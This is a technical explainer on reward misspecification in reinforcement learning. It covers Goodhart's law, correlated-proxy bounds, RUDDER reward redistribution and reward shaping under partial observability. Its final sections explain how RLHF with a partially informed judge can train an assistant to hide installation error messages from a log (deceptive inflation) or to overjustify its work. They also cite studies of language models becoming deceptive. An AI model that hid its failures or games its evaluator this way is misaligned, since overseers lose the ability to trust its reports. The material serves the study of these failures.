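Optimising an imperfect proxy reward often improves behaviour at first and worsens it later. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically.

Suppose a proxy swaps the rewards of the two best actions in the three-action task, so that X, Y and Z earn 2, 3 and 0. An agent that starts by choosing at random has a true return of 16.7. It raises its proxy return fastest by choosing Z less often, Y much more often and X slightly more often. By the time it never chooses Z, it chooses X 40 per cent of the time and Y 60 per cent, for a true return of 24. From this point on the edge of the triangle, it can raise the proxy return further only by replacing X with Y, which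 lowers the true return to 20.

In larger tasks, the region of possible visit counts has many flat faces. If the angle between the two canonicalised rewards is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the region, training at first raises both returns. The training path bends each time it meets a new face, and after any bend the true return may start to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows that this angle is at most θ. A training step moves the visit counts in some direction, at an angle φ to the proxy. If φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, the step can't lower the return under any reward within θ of the proxy. If the sum is larger, it lowers the return under at least one of them. The designer should therefore stop when

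(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (size of the canonicalised proxy).

In the example, the size is 2.16 and the angle is about 38 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy return rises by 2.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 along the edge, so training stops at the corner with a true return of 24. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.56, and training would continue until the true return had fallen to 20. However, if the proxy was correct, stopping at the corner gives a return of 26 instead of 30.

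Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in generated grids, trees and random tasks, using proxies at various distances from the true reward. More optimisation eventually lowered the true return in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large tasks, and a valid bound on the angle, which might come from expert judgements of the true reward.

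*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for methods that use a proxy to steer a trained model's outputs. Under conditions that two such methods satisfy, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, one strength is best, and a designer who can measure the true reward can find that strength by increasing optimisation until that reward drops.

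### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches the true objective in the behaviour they have seen. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

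Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a good proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits, but it can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, the agent that ended up always choosing Y has not hacked its reward, because its return of 20 is above the 16.7 from choosing at random.

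Their main theorem bounds the true reward of any policy that takes no action in a state where the base policy never takes it:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Both gains are increases in average reward over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. It is the sum of (new count − base count)² / base count over all state-action pairs, with each policy's counts scaled to add up to 1.

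The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. The error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A new policy can inflate the proxy only by visiting high-error places more often than the base policy does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this inflation to at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².

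In the three-action example with a random base policy, the correlation is 0.79. At the corner of the path, the theorem guarantees a true return at least 4.5 above the base policy's, and the actual gain is 7.3. For the policy that always chooses Y, the guaranteed gain is 3.1 and the actual gain is 3.3. A designer who maximised the guarantee would stop short of always choosing Y.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a task where a better policy exists but the guarantee's lower bound never rises above zero. In such a task, maximising the bound prevents reward hacking but does not guarantee any improvement.

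The theorem also suggests changing a common safeguard. When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's action probabilities differ from those of an earlier version. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on action probabilities can't give a general guarantee of this kind, because small changes to those probabilities in each state can lead the agent to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. When a chatbot's whole response counts as one action, there are no later states to affect, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

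They tested a penalty on √χ², using a neural network to estimate how far the visit counts had moved. The table shows the median true reward in four of their five environments. For the language model, a larger reward model was used as the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
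| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone was much worse than keeping the base policy in all four tasks. The penalty on visit counts improved on the base policy in every task, while the KL penalty made almost no difference in the pandemic task and did not help with glucose control. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to set the strength some other way.

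Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. For each policy, they work out which of all the rewards with correlation r would be the worst for it, and they train the agent to do well under that reward. With gains measured as before, this gives

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the three-action example, the new bound guarantees gains of 7.3 at the corner and 3.3 for always choosing Y. These equal the true gains, because no reward with the same correlation would give either policy a smaller gain. In experiments on the same kinds of tasks, the method achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty, and its true returns were competitive.

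Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method had trained its estimating network too little. Its policies still took some actions that the base policy never takes. For those actions, the correlation gives no information and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. More training made them much rarer. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network detected none, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. They had to try several values of r and chose among them by worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. However, the guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

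## Moving delayed rewards to earlier steps

Even a designer who has exactly the right reward may have trouble if it arrives late. A chess player learns the result only after the last move, by which time dozens of moves could have caused it. Reward redistribution addresses this by moving reward between the time steps of an episode while keeping the episode's total. (S′-redistribution, by contrast, moves reward between the possible next states of a single step.)

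### Why late rewards slow learning

Agents have two main ways of estimating how good an action is, and delayed rewards harm both. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) analysed each in *RUDDER*.

Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, update an estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the next step. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and all estimates start at zero. The first episode then changes only the estimate for the last step, and each later episode can extend the change back by one more step. The correction also shrinks with each step back, because an update moves an estimate only a fraction of the way towards the value computed from the next step. If that fraction is a tenth, an action ten steps before the last gets its first correction in the eleventh episode at the earliest, and the correction is 0.1¹¹ of the reward. Until the estimates converge,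 they are biased, meaning wrong on average. Some methods pass a reward back many steps at once, but its effect still shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

Monte Carlo methods avoid this bias by averaging the total reward that followed an action, but that total is also affected by chance events after the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of someone who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The profit on each sale also depends on delivery costs, which vary with the weather, so it takes many sales to find out. A noisy reward at the end of an episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier action that could have led to it, and the number of such actions can grow exponentially with the delay.

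### Return-equivalent processes

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every trajectory (a possible sequence of states and actions).

Redistribution produces strictly return-equivalent processes, and the proof that this is safe takes only a few lines. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is

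J = Σ (probability of the trajectory) × (total reward of the trajectory),

summed over all trajectories. The probabilities depend on the policy and the dynamics, which redistribution leaves alone. If every trajectory also keeps its total, every term in the sum stays the same, and so does J. All policies therefore keep their returns, which preserves the whole policy ordering as well as the optimal policies. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for agents that can't see the full state.

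Suppose a robot has three steps to open a locked door. On the first it takes a key or leaves it, on the second it walks or runs down a corridor, and on the third it tries the door. If it runs, it drops the key half the time. The robot gets a reward of 10 if the door opens and nothing otherwise, so if it takes the key, its expected reward is 10 for walking and 5 for running.

The designer gives a reward of 4 for taking the key. To keep every total the same, they must then give only 6 when the door opens, and subtract 4 if the robot took the key but the door stays shut. If they forget to subtract it, running with the key is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. A robot that had learned only to run would then turn down another job worth 6, although that job is better.

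The theorem compares returns from the start of the episode, so it doesn't guarantee that the redistributed rewards help an agent learn. A program could credit the whole 10 to the first step after the episode ends. Every total would be correct, but an agent that judges each action by the rewards that follow it would find no difference between walking and running. Redistribution is therefore more useful if it is causal, meaning that the expected reward at each step depends only on what has happened so far.

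### How RUDDER redistributes a return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, RUDDER, learns where to put the reward. It has three steps:

1. Predict the return. A neural network with a memory, called an LSTM, reads completed episodes and learns to predict the final return at every time step.
2. Take differences. The new reward for each step is the change in the prediction, so a step that raises the expected return earns a positive reward.
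3. Correct the remainder. The program adds whatever is missing from the true return, either after the last step or in equal parts over the episode.

Suppose the door opens in an episode, and the network predicts a return of 6 after the first step, 9 after the second and 8 after the third. The new rewards are 6, 3 and −1. They add up to the last prediction, 8, because the earlier predictions cancel. The true return was 10, so the program adds another 2 at the end.

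The network's input is the differences between successive steps instead of the states alone. At the door, the state records whether the robot has the key, so a network could predict the return from that state without using the earlier step when the robot took the key. A network without memory has to predict the return separately at each step. Its errors differ from step to step, and those differences become spurious rewards. Successive LSTM predictions share the same memory, so more of their errors cancel.

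### The "optimal" redistribution

A redistribution is optimal, in Arjona-Medina and colleagues' sense, if the expected future reward is zero after every step. They proved that for a given policy this happens exactly when the average new reward at step t is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q belongs to the original task with the late reward, and the first step simply earns Q(s₀, a₀). Perfect predictions would produce these rewards. If the robot with the key currently walks half the time and runs half the time, taking the key is worth 7.5, and the rewards are as follows.

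| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, walks, opens the door | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the key, runs, keeps it, opens the door | 7.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Takes the key, runs, drops it | 7.5 | −2.5 | −5 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can now compare actions by their average immediate reward. Walking earns 5 more than running, which is also the difference between their Q-values. This works only with an optimal redistribution. Under the hand-made split that gives a reward of 4 for the key, walking and running both earn 0 immediately, so an agent that ignored later rewards would be indifferent between them.

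The table also shows why such rewards need not be Markov. Trying the door with the key earns 0 after a walk and 5 after a run, although the state and action are the same. A reward that depended only on the current state and action could not keep the expected future reward at zero and also preserve each episode's total. The expected future reward has to be zero after walking with the key, so trying the door with it would have to earn 0. By the same argument, trying the door without the key would also have to earn 0. The two running episodes would then have equal totals, although one is worth 10 and the other 0. RUDDER therefore lets the reward depend on the previous state and action too, while the dynamics stay Markov.

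"Optimal" refers only to the current policy. Once the robot always walks, taking the key is worth 10 and walking should earn 0, so the predictor has to keep learning. Each version preserves the optimal policies, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that proving the combined process converges to an optimal policy is difficult.

### Redistribution compared with a potential

Potential-based shaping adds a telescoping term but keeps the original late reward, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can remain exponentially slow. The remaining delay depends on the potential. If the potential equals the value function, as on the six-square floor, no delay remains, but with a potential half as large, half of the final reward still arrives at the end. RUDDER's practical advantage is therefore its method for identifying which steps deserve credit for the reward.

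Without discounting, every redistribution is also potential-based, if the potential can depend on the whole history. The potential is the sum of the new rewards so far minus the sum of the original rewards so far. It is zero before and after the episode, and each new reward equals the original reward plus the change in potential. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this form to train conversational agents. It sets the potential to zero at both ends of a conversation, so the last turn receives the final reward minus the credit already given.

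### What the experiments found

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one task, only the first action matters, but random later events add noise to the final reward. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to learn the right action.

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 | Delay of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
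| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,667 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 41,922 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 171,572 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential, but in these figures it grows more slowly. The first ten extra steps of delay multiplied Q-learning's time by 2.6 and the next ten by 1.8, whereas exponential growth would have multiplied it by the same factor both times.

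In another task, an agent had to accept an immediate loss of 50 to gain 150 eighteen steps later. RUDDER learned to do this faster than several kinds of potential-based shaping, even though the shaping potentials came from RUDDER's redistributed rewards. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo methods, which can solve this task very quickly.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29. Chance alone would often produce a split as uneven as 29 to 23. The improvement was considerable in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. They caution that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, because training the predictor takes time.

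### Discounting breaks the simple version

All of RUDDER's experiments used a discount factor of 1. With discounting, a reward's weight depends on when it arrives, so moving it changes its discounted value even if the undiscounted total stays the same.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent chooses between two three-step jobs. One gives a reward of 10 on the third step, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 at the start. The other gives a reward of 9 on the first step, which is worth 9, so it is the better job. If the designer moves the reward of 10 to the first step, that job is worth 10 and the agent switches to it. The move changes the best policy even though each job's undiscounted total stays the same.

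The designer can fix this by giving a reward of 8.1 on the first step instead of 10. In general, a reward that moves k steps earlier has to be multiplied by γᵏ. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) proves a version of this for episodes divided into segments, where every policy keeps its value if the new rewards in each segment have the same discounted sum as the old ones. The same problem arises in other conversions between models. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), which translates decision problems into games, finds that small delays are harmless for total rewards but not for discounted ones.

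### Later methods and the missing remainder

RUDDER's guarantee also depends on its third step, the correction. Without it, each episode's total reward is the network's final prediction for that episode. If the network predicts 8 for an episode worth 10 and 9 for one worth 7, the agent learns to prefer the worse episode.

Several later methods leave out the correction and train on a learned reward alone. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the basic approach, which fits a reward for each state-action pair so that the sum over an episode is close to the true return. The fit minimises the average squared error, so individual episodes can still have the wrong total. Sometimes no reward of this form can match the true returns. For example, an episode's return might be 10 if the agent's first and last choices match and 0 if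 they don't, when the state doesn't record the first choice. If all combinations are equally common in the data, the best fit gives every episode a total of 5, so the agent no longer has any reason to make its choices match.

*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) reduces the computation needed for this fitting by using random parts of each episode, but this doesn't restore the exact total. It also describes a simpler method, IRCR, which rewards each state-action pair with the average return of the episodes that contained it. This can fail when episodes differ in length. For example, a one-step route with an original return of 10 still gets 10, while a three-step route with an original return of 8 gets 8 at each step, for a total of 24.

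These methods can still learn well if the fitted totals are accurate, but the return-equivalence theorem does not cover them. Their errors are those of a proxy reward, so the relevant bounds are those in the previous section. *Latent Reward* (2024) lists other successors to RUDDER, which compare demonstrations with one another or use different networks to predict the return. The theorem applies with any predictor if the program gives the agent the remainder as reward.

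Normalising the credits can also break the guarantee. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) divide a language model's reward among parts of its answer and note that the shares must add up to 1. But in their main experiment they divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values, which makes them add up to 1 only if none is negative. For instance, shares of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 would become 0.57, 0.29 and −0.14, and about 29 per cent of the reward would be lost.

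A method can also change the total safely if it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. They replace various combinations of its actions with choices from a baseline policy and credit each action with its average effect on the return. The credits add up to the episode's return minus the return of a run in which the baseline policy made every choice. If the baseline policy is fixed, the average amount subtracted is the same for every policy. The return already includes discounting, so the agent must not discount the credits again.

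In training, though, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline. Every policy then has an expected total of zero, so the totals can no longer be used to rank policies. The guarantee depends instead on their proof that the average policy update is the same as with the original reward. This proof covers policy-gradient algorithms but not every learner.

They compared their method with RUDDER and other methods on a task in which an agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn a final reward. A shortcut worth just under half as much is always available. All methods started with one successful episode in memory. The earlier methods had all failed by the time the chain reached 15 steps, and only the new method, combined with replay of the most informative parts of past episodes, still worked on longer chains. It needed fewer episodes but not less simulation in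 total, because it simulated 16 alternative runs for each real one.

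## When the agent or the judge cannot see everything

The classic theorems assume that the agent can see which state it is in. They also take the reward as given, regardless of who assigned it or what that person saw. In practice, a robot may lack a sensor, and the person who rates its work may see only a written log. Shaping still preserves the ranking of policies when the agent's view is incomplete, though the shaping rewards can reveal information the agent won't have later. A judge who sees only part of what happened can assign rewards that favour the wrong behaviour.

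### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose the robot on six squares loses the sensor that shows its row. It starts in the left column, in the top or bottom row with equal probability. Its task is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state.

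An agent that knows the dynamics can keep a belief b, which gives the probability of each state in light of everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ b(s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the robot had a faulty sensor that showed the correct row 80 per cent of the time, one reading of "top" would raise its belief in the top row from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot can also learn by acting. After one move up it must be in the top row, because a robot that was already there stays where it is.

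The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps predict future states and rewards. Fischer and Taş (2020) explain in *Information Particle Filter Tree* that a POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and that a policy assigns an action to each belief.

### Potentials over states, beliefs and histories

A designer who trains the robot in a simulator can see its true position and use a potential over the true states. The shaping rewards along any run still telescope to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent knew. This total, averaged over the possible starting states, is the same constant for every policy, including policies that react only to the latest observation. If the potential is minus the number of moves to the goal, it starts at −2 or −3, so every policy gains 2.5 on average. The usual conditions on discounting and episode endings apply, and the distribution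 of starting states must be fixed, because an agent that could influence where its next episode starts could influence the constant.

The potential can also depend on the agent's belief b, which makes the shaping reward γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). The simplest choice is the average potential of the states the agent might be in. The robot's first belief then has a potential of −2.5. Moving up raises the potential to −2 and earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2.5 = 0.7. If the potential depended on the true state instead, the same move would earn 1.2 from the bottom row and 0.2 from the top row, which also averages 0.7.

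Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, show that potentials defined on the agent's beliefs preserve the optimal policy. They use the argument for ordinary MDPs, with beliefs in place of states. The beliefs don't have to be accurate for the shaping rewards to cancel, because an inaccurate belief is still a function of the agent's history, and any potential over histories telescopes. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result about histories for fully observed tasks and use a potential that grows with each subgoal the agent has reached. Ten volunteers supplied the subgoals, which sped up learning in all three test domains.

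*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies belief potentials to tasks with several stages. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages, such as "has two of the four flags", and the events that lead from one to the next. An agent that detects these events unreliably can't be sure which stage it has reached. It therefore keeps a belief over the stages and receives shaping rewards for changes in their average potential under that belief.

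### When the reward gives away the hidden state

The definitions imply a drawback to potentials over hidden states. If the agent can observe its rewards, it may be able to infer its state from the shaping reward. Every policy's return still shifts by the same constant, but the agent can now follow policies that depend on the shaping reward, and these fail once the designer removes it.

Suppose a robot faces two doors, and the correct one is equally likely to be the left or the right. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −10, and either ends the episode. Before choosing, the robot can spend a step reading a sign that names the correct door, for a reward of −1, or spend a step waiting, for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, reading the sign and then opening the correct door has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while guessing has an expected value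 of 0.

The designer now gives a potential of 1 to states where the left door is correct and 0 to all others, including the end of the episode. Waiting earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the left door is correct and 0 if the right one is. A robot that observes this reward can wait once and then open the correct door, so it no longer needs the sign.

| Policy | Return in training, with shaping | Return in training, without the shaping part | Return after the designer removes shaping |
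|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sign, then open the door it names | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, then choose a door by the reward | 8.5 | 9 | 0 |

Shaping lowers both policies' returns by exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. But after training, waiting always earns 0, so the second policy always opens the right-hand door and is wrong half the time.

Agents can make good use of such information. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) had agents include the reward in their belief updates and found that this could speed up planning and improve its solutions. This is an advantage if the same rewards will be available later, but shaping rewards usually won't be.

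A potential over the agent's beliefs avoids the leak, because the agent could have calculated the reward itself. In the example, the average potential before the robot reads the sign is 0.5, so waiting earns −0.05 whichever door is correct. Alternatively, the designer can keep the potential over true states but exclude rewards from the policy's inputs. The training program can then use the rewards to improve the policy between episodes, but the robot can't react to them during an episode.

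### Planning a few steps ahead

Shaping has a different effect on an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Such an agent compares all plans of a fixed length from its current belief, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again. For a plan of H steps, the shaping rewards leave a term γᴴΦ(b_H) that depends on the belief b_H at the end of the plan, as they do in an episode that stops at a state with a nonzero potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this term as a bias.

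The bias can help a short-sighted planner, because the potential at the end of a plan serves as an estimate of the rewards still to come. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) tested this on RockSample, a standard problem in which an agent moves around a grid with rocks of unknown quality. The agent can check a rock from a distance, and it earns 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid.

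A planner that looks only a step or two ahead tends to leave as soon as it can, because the reward of 10 for leaving is certain and close. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the designer gives a potential of 15 to the belief the agent will have after checking a rock. Checking now appears to be worth 0.95 × 15 = 14.25, so the agent stays. Eck and colleagues tried three potentials, which favoured certainty about the rocks, closeness to unchecked rocks, and checking the rocks before leaving. With all three, the agent earned more of the original reward at the shortest planning horizons, and none was significantly worse than no shaping at any horizon. The potential for checking before leaving helped by far the most.

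Shaping improves the planner's choices by changing how it ranks its options, so a bad potential could just as easily make those choices worse. Fischer and Taş specify that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for infinite horizons.

Fischer and Taş use potentials that measure how much the agent knows, so it earns a reward for gaining information. They reason that V* is usually higher at beliefs close to certainty, because an agent that knows more can make better decisions. Their main measure is negative entropy, Σ b(s) log b(s), which is 0 when the agent is certain and falls as it becomes less certain. Using these potentials considerably improved planning in problems where the agent must gather information before it can act well.

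They also tested a version without the discount factor in the shaping term, which the theorem doesn't cover. As with the humanoid robot, dropping the factor adds a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(b′) at every step. With negative entropy as Φ, this is a small penalty for being uncertain. At γ = 0.95, an agent that can't tell which of two states it is in loses about 0.035 per step, which could lead it to gather information that its task doesn't require.

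Heinonen and colleagues applied belief potentials to a harder search problem. A simulated insect searches an 81-by-41 grid for the source of a smell. Turbulent wind breaks the scent into patches, so the insect detects it only occasionally. The insect maintains a belief about where the source is and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. The potential is the negative of an increasing function of the distance to the source, averaged over that belief. The planning algorithm computes expected rewards from the insect's belief, so the shaping can't reveal the source's position.

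With a well-chosen potential, the algorithm needed far fewer rounds to find a good policy, and the unshaped version seemed unable to catch up however many rounds it ran. The resulting policies found the source faster on average than every rule of thumb Heinonen and colleagues tested. But shaping also made the policy's performance fluctuate more from round to round, and one potential that worked very well at γ = 0.98 did badly at every other discount factor they tried. On small grids of around a hundred points, shaping was unnecessary and even counterproductive. They also warn against directly rewarding the insect for each detection. Such a reward is not potential-based and would give the insect a reason to linger in the scent.

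### A judge who sees only part of what happened

In all these cases, the reward is correct even if the agent doesn't know its state. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, and a program infers from their choices how good each run was. If people see everything, enough comparisons determine the return of every run up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people don't see everything.

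In their model, the agent sees the full state, but the judge sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Different runs can produce the same log. After reading one, the judge has a belief B about which run produced it, and estimates the return by averaging over the possibilities. The apparent return of a run s is therefore

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | log of s) × G(s′),

where G is the actual return and the sum covers all runs s′ that the judge considers possible. The judge is more likely to choose a run the higher its apparent return is compared with the other's. As in most models of RLHF, the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in apparent return and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better-looking run.

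Standard RLHF treats each comparison as if the judge saw both runs in full. With enough comparisons, it can calculate all the differences in apparent return, but it treats them as differences in actual return. If each state always produces the same observation, it learns the apparent return, G_obs, up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the average apparent return, instead of J, the average actual return. Lang and colleagues point out that the same applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

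The two averages are equal if the judge knows both the agent's exact policy and the dynamics, and reasons perfectly. Such a judge may misjudge individual runs, but the errors cancel on average. Even if it saw nothing, it could give correct feedback by calculating the policy's expected return. Real judges don't know the policy, which changes during training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

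Lang and colleagues measure a policy's overestimation error E⁺, which is the average amount by which the judge overrates its runs, counting zero for runs the judge doesn't overrate. The underestimation error E⁻ is the corresponding average for runs the judge underrates. They use these to define two kinds of failure relative to the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
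- **Overjustification.** The policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower actual return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, these are the only ways to fail. More precisely, suppose the truly best policy doesn't maximise apparent return, and training finds a policy that maximises apparent return but isn't truly best. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. One can see this from the identity

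J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

### Hidden error messages

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant sets up software on a user's computer, and the judge sees only the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure then subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden errors, but it leaves no trace in the log.

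If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. A judge who thinks these are equally likely estimates a return of −2. The table gives the actual and apparent returns for this judge when CUDA installation succeeds half the time. It also gives them for a more suspicious judge, who thinks a hidden failure has probability 0.9, when installation succeeds one time in ten.

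| After installing the drivers | Actual (success 50%) | Apparent (suspicion 50%) | Actual (success 10%) | Apparent (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try to install CUDA with normal logging. But hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5, because the judge scores a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at its actual value of −4. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the judge would have to assign a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure whenever the log mentions only the drivers.

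More suspicion doesn't solve the problem in general. In the second case, the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the assistant should stop, but the judge now assumes that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten, with normal logging, because a visible failure looks better to the judge than an ambiguous log. This behavior is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that if installation sometimes succeeds, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy. Trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

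In the other example, an assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the assistant installed NumPy successfully or never tried. The assistant can also choose detailed logging, which shows that the installation worked but clutters the output. If the installation succeeds half the time and the clutter lowers the return by 1, the default setting has the highest actual return.

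If a judge who sees no mention of NumPy in the log is 90 per cent sure that it installed correctly, the assistant learns to skip the installation. If the judge is only 10 per cent sure, the assistant learns to use detailed logging. It never learns to use the default setting, whatever the judge's level of trust, because a successful installation then produces the same log as skipping it, and a failed one adds an error.

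Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by training on the choices of a simulated judge. In the CUDA example, the assistant began hiding errors at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory in all but four of the settings tested. The examples are tiny, but Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models became deceptive after training with judges who had partial information or limited time.

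### What a correct model of the judge can recover

Part of the problem is that the program assumes the judge saw everything. If it were given exactly what the judge believes after reading each log, it could search for a return function G whose average over those beliefs explains the judge's choices.

Several return functions may explain the judge's choices equally well. Lang and colleagues proved that these are exactly the true return function plus a constant plus any element of what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the returns that come from some reward function over states and average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible log.

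In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages, so the judge's comparisons reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the judge considers them equally likely, true values of 10 for each lead to the same choices as values of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded. Under the second pair of values, hiding errors would be worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and normal logging −1.5, so a program could model the judge perfectly and still train the assistant to hide errors.

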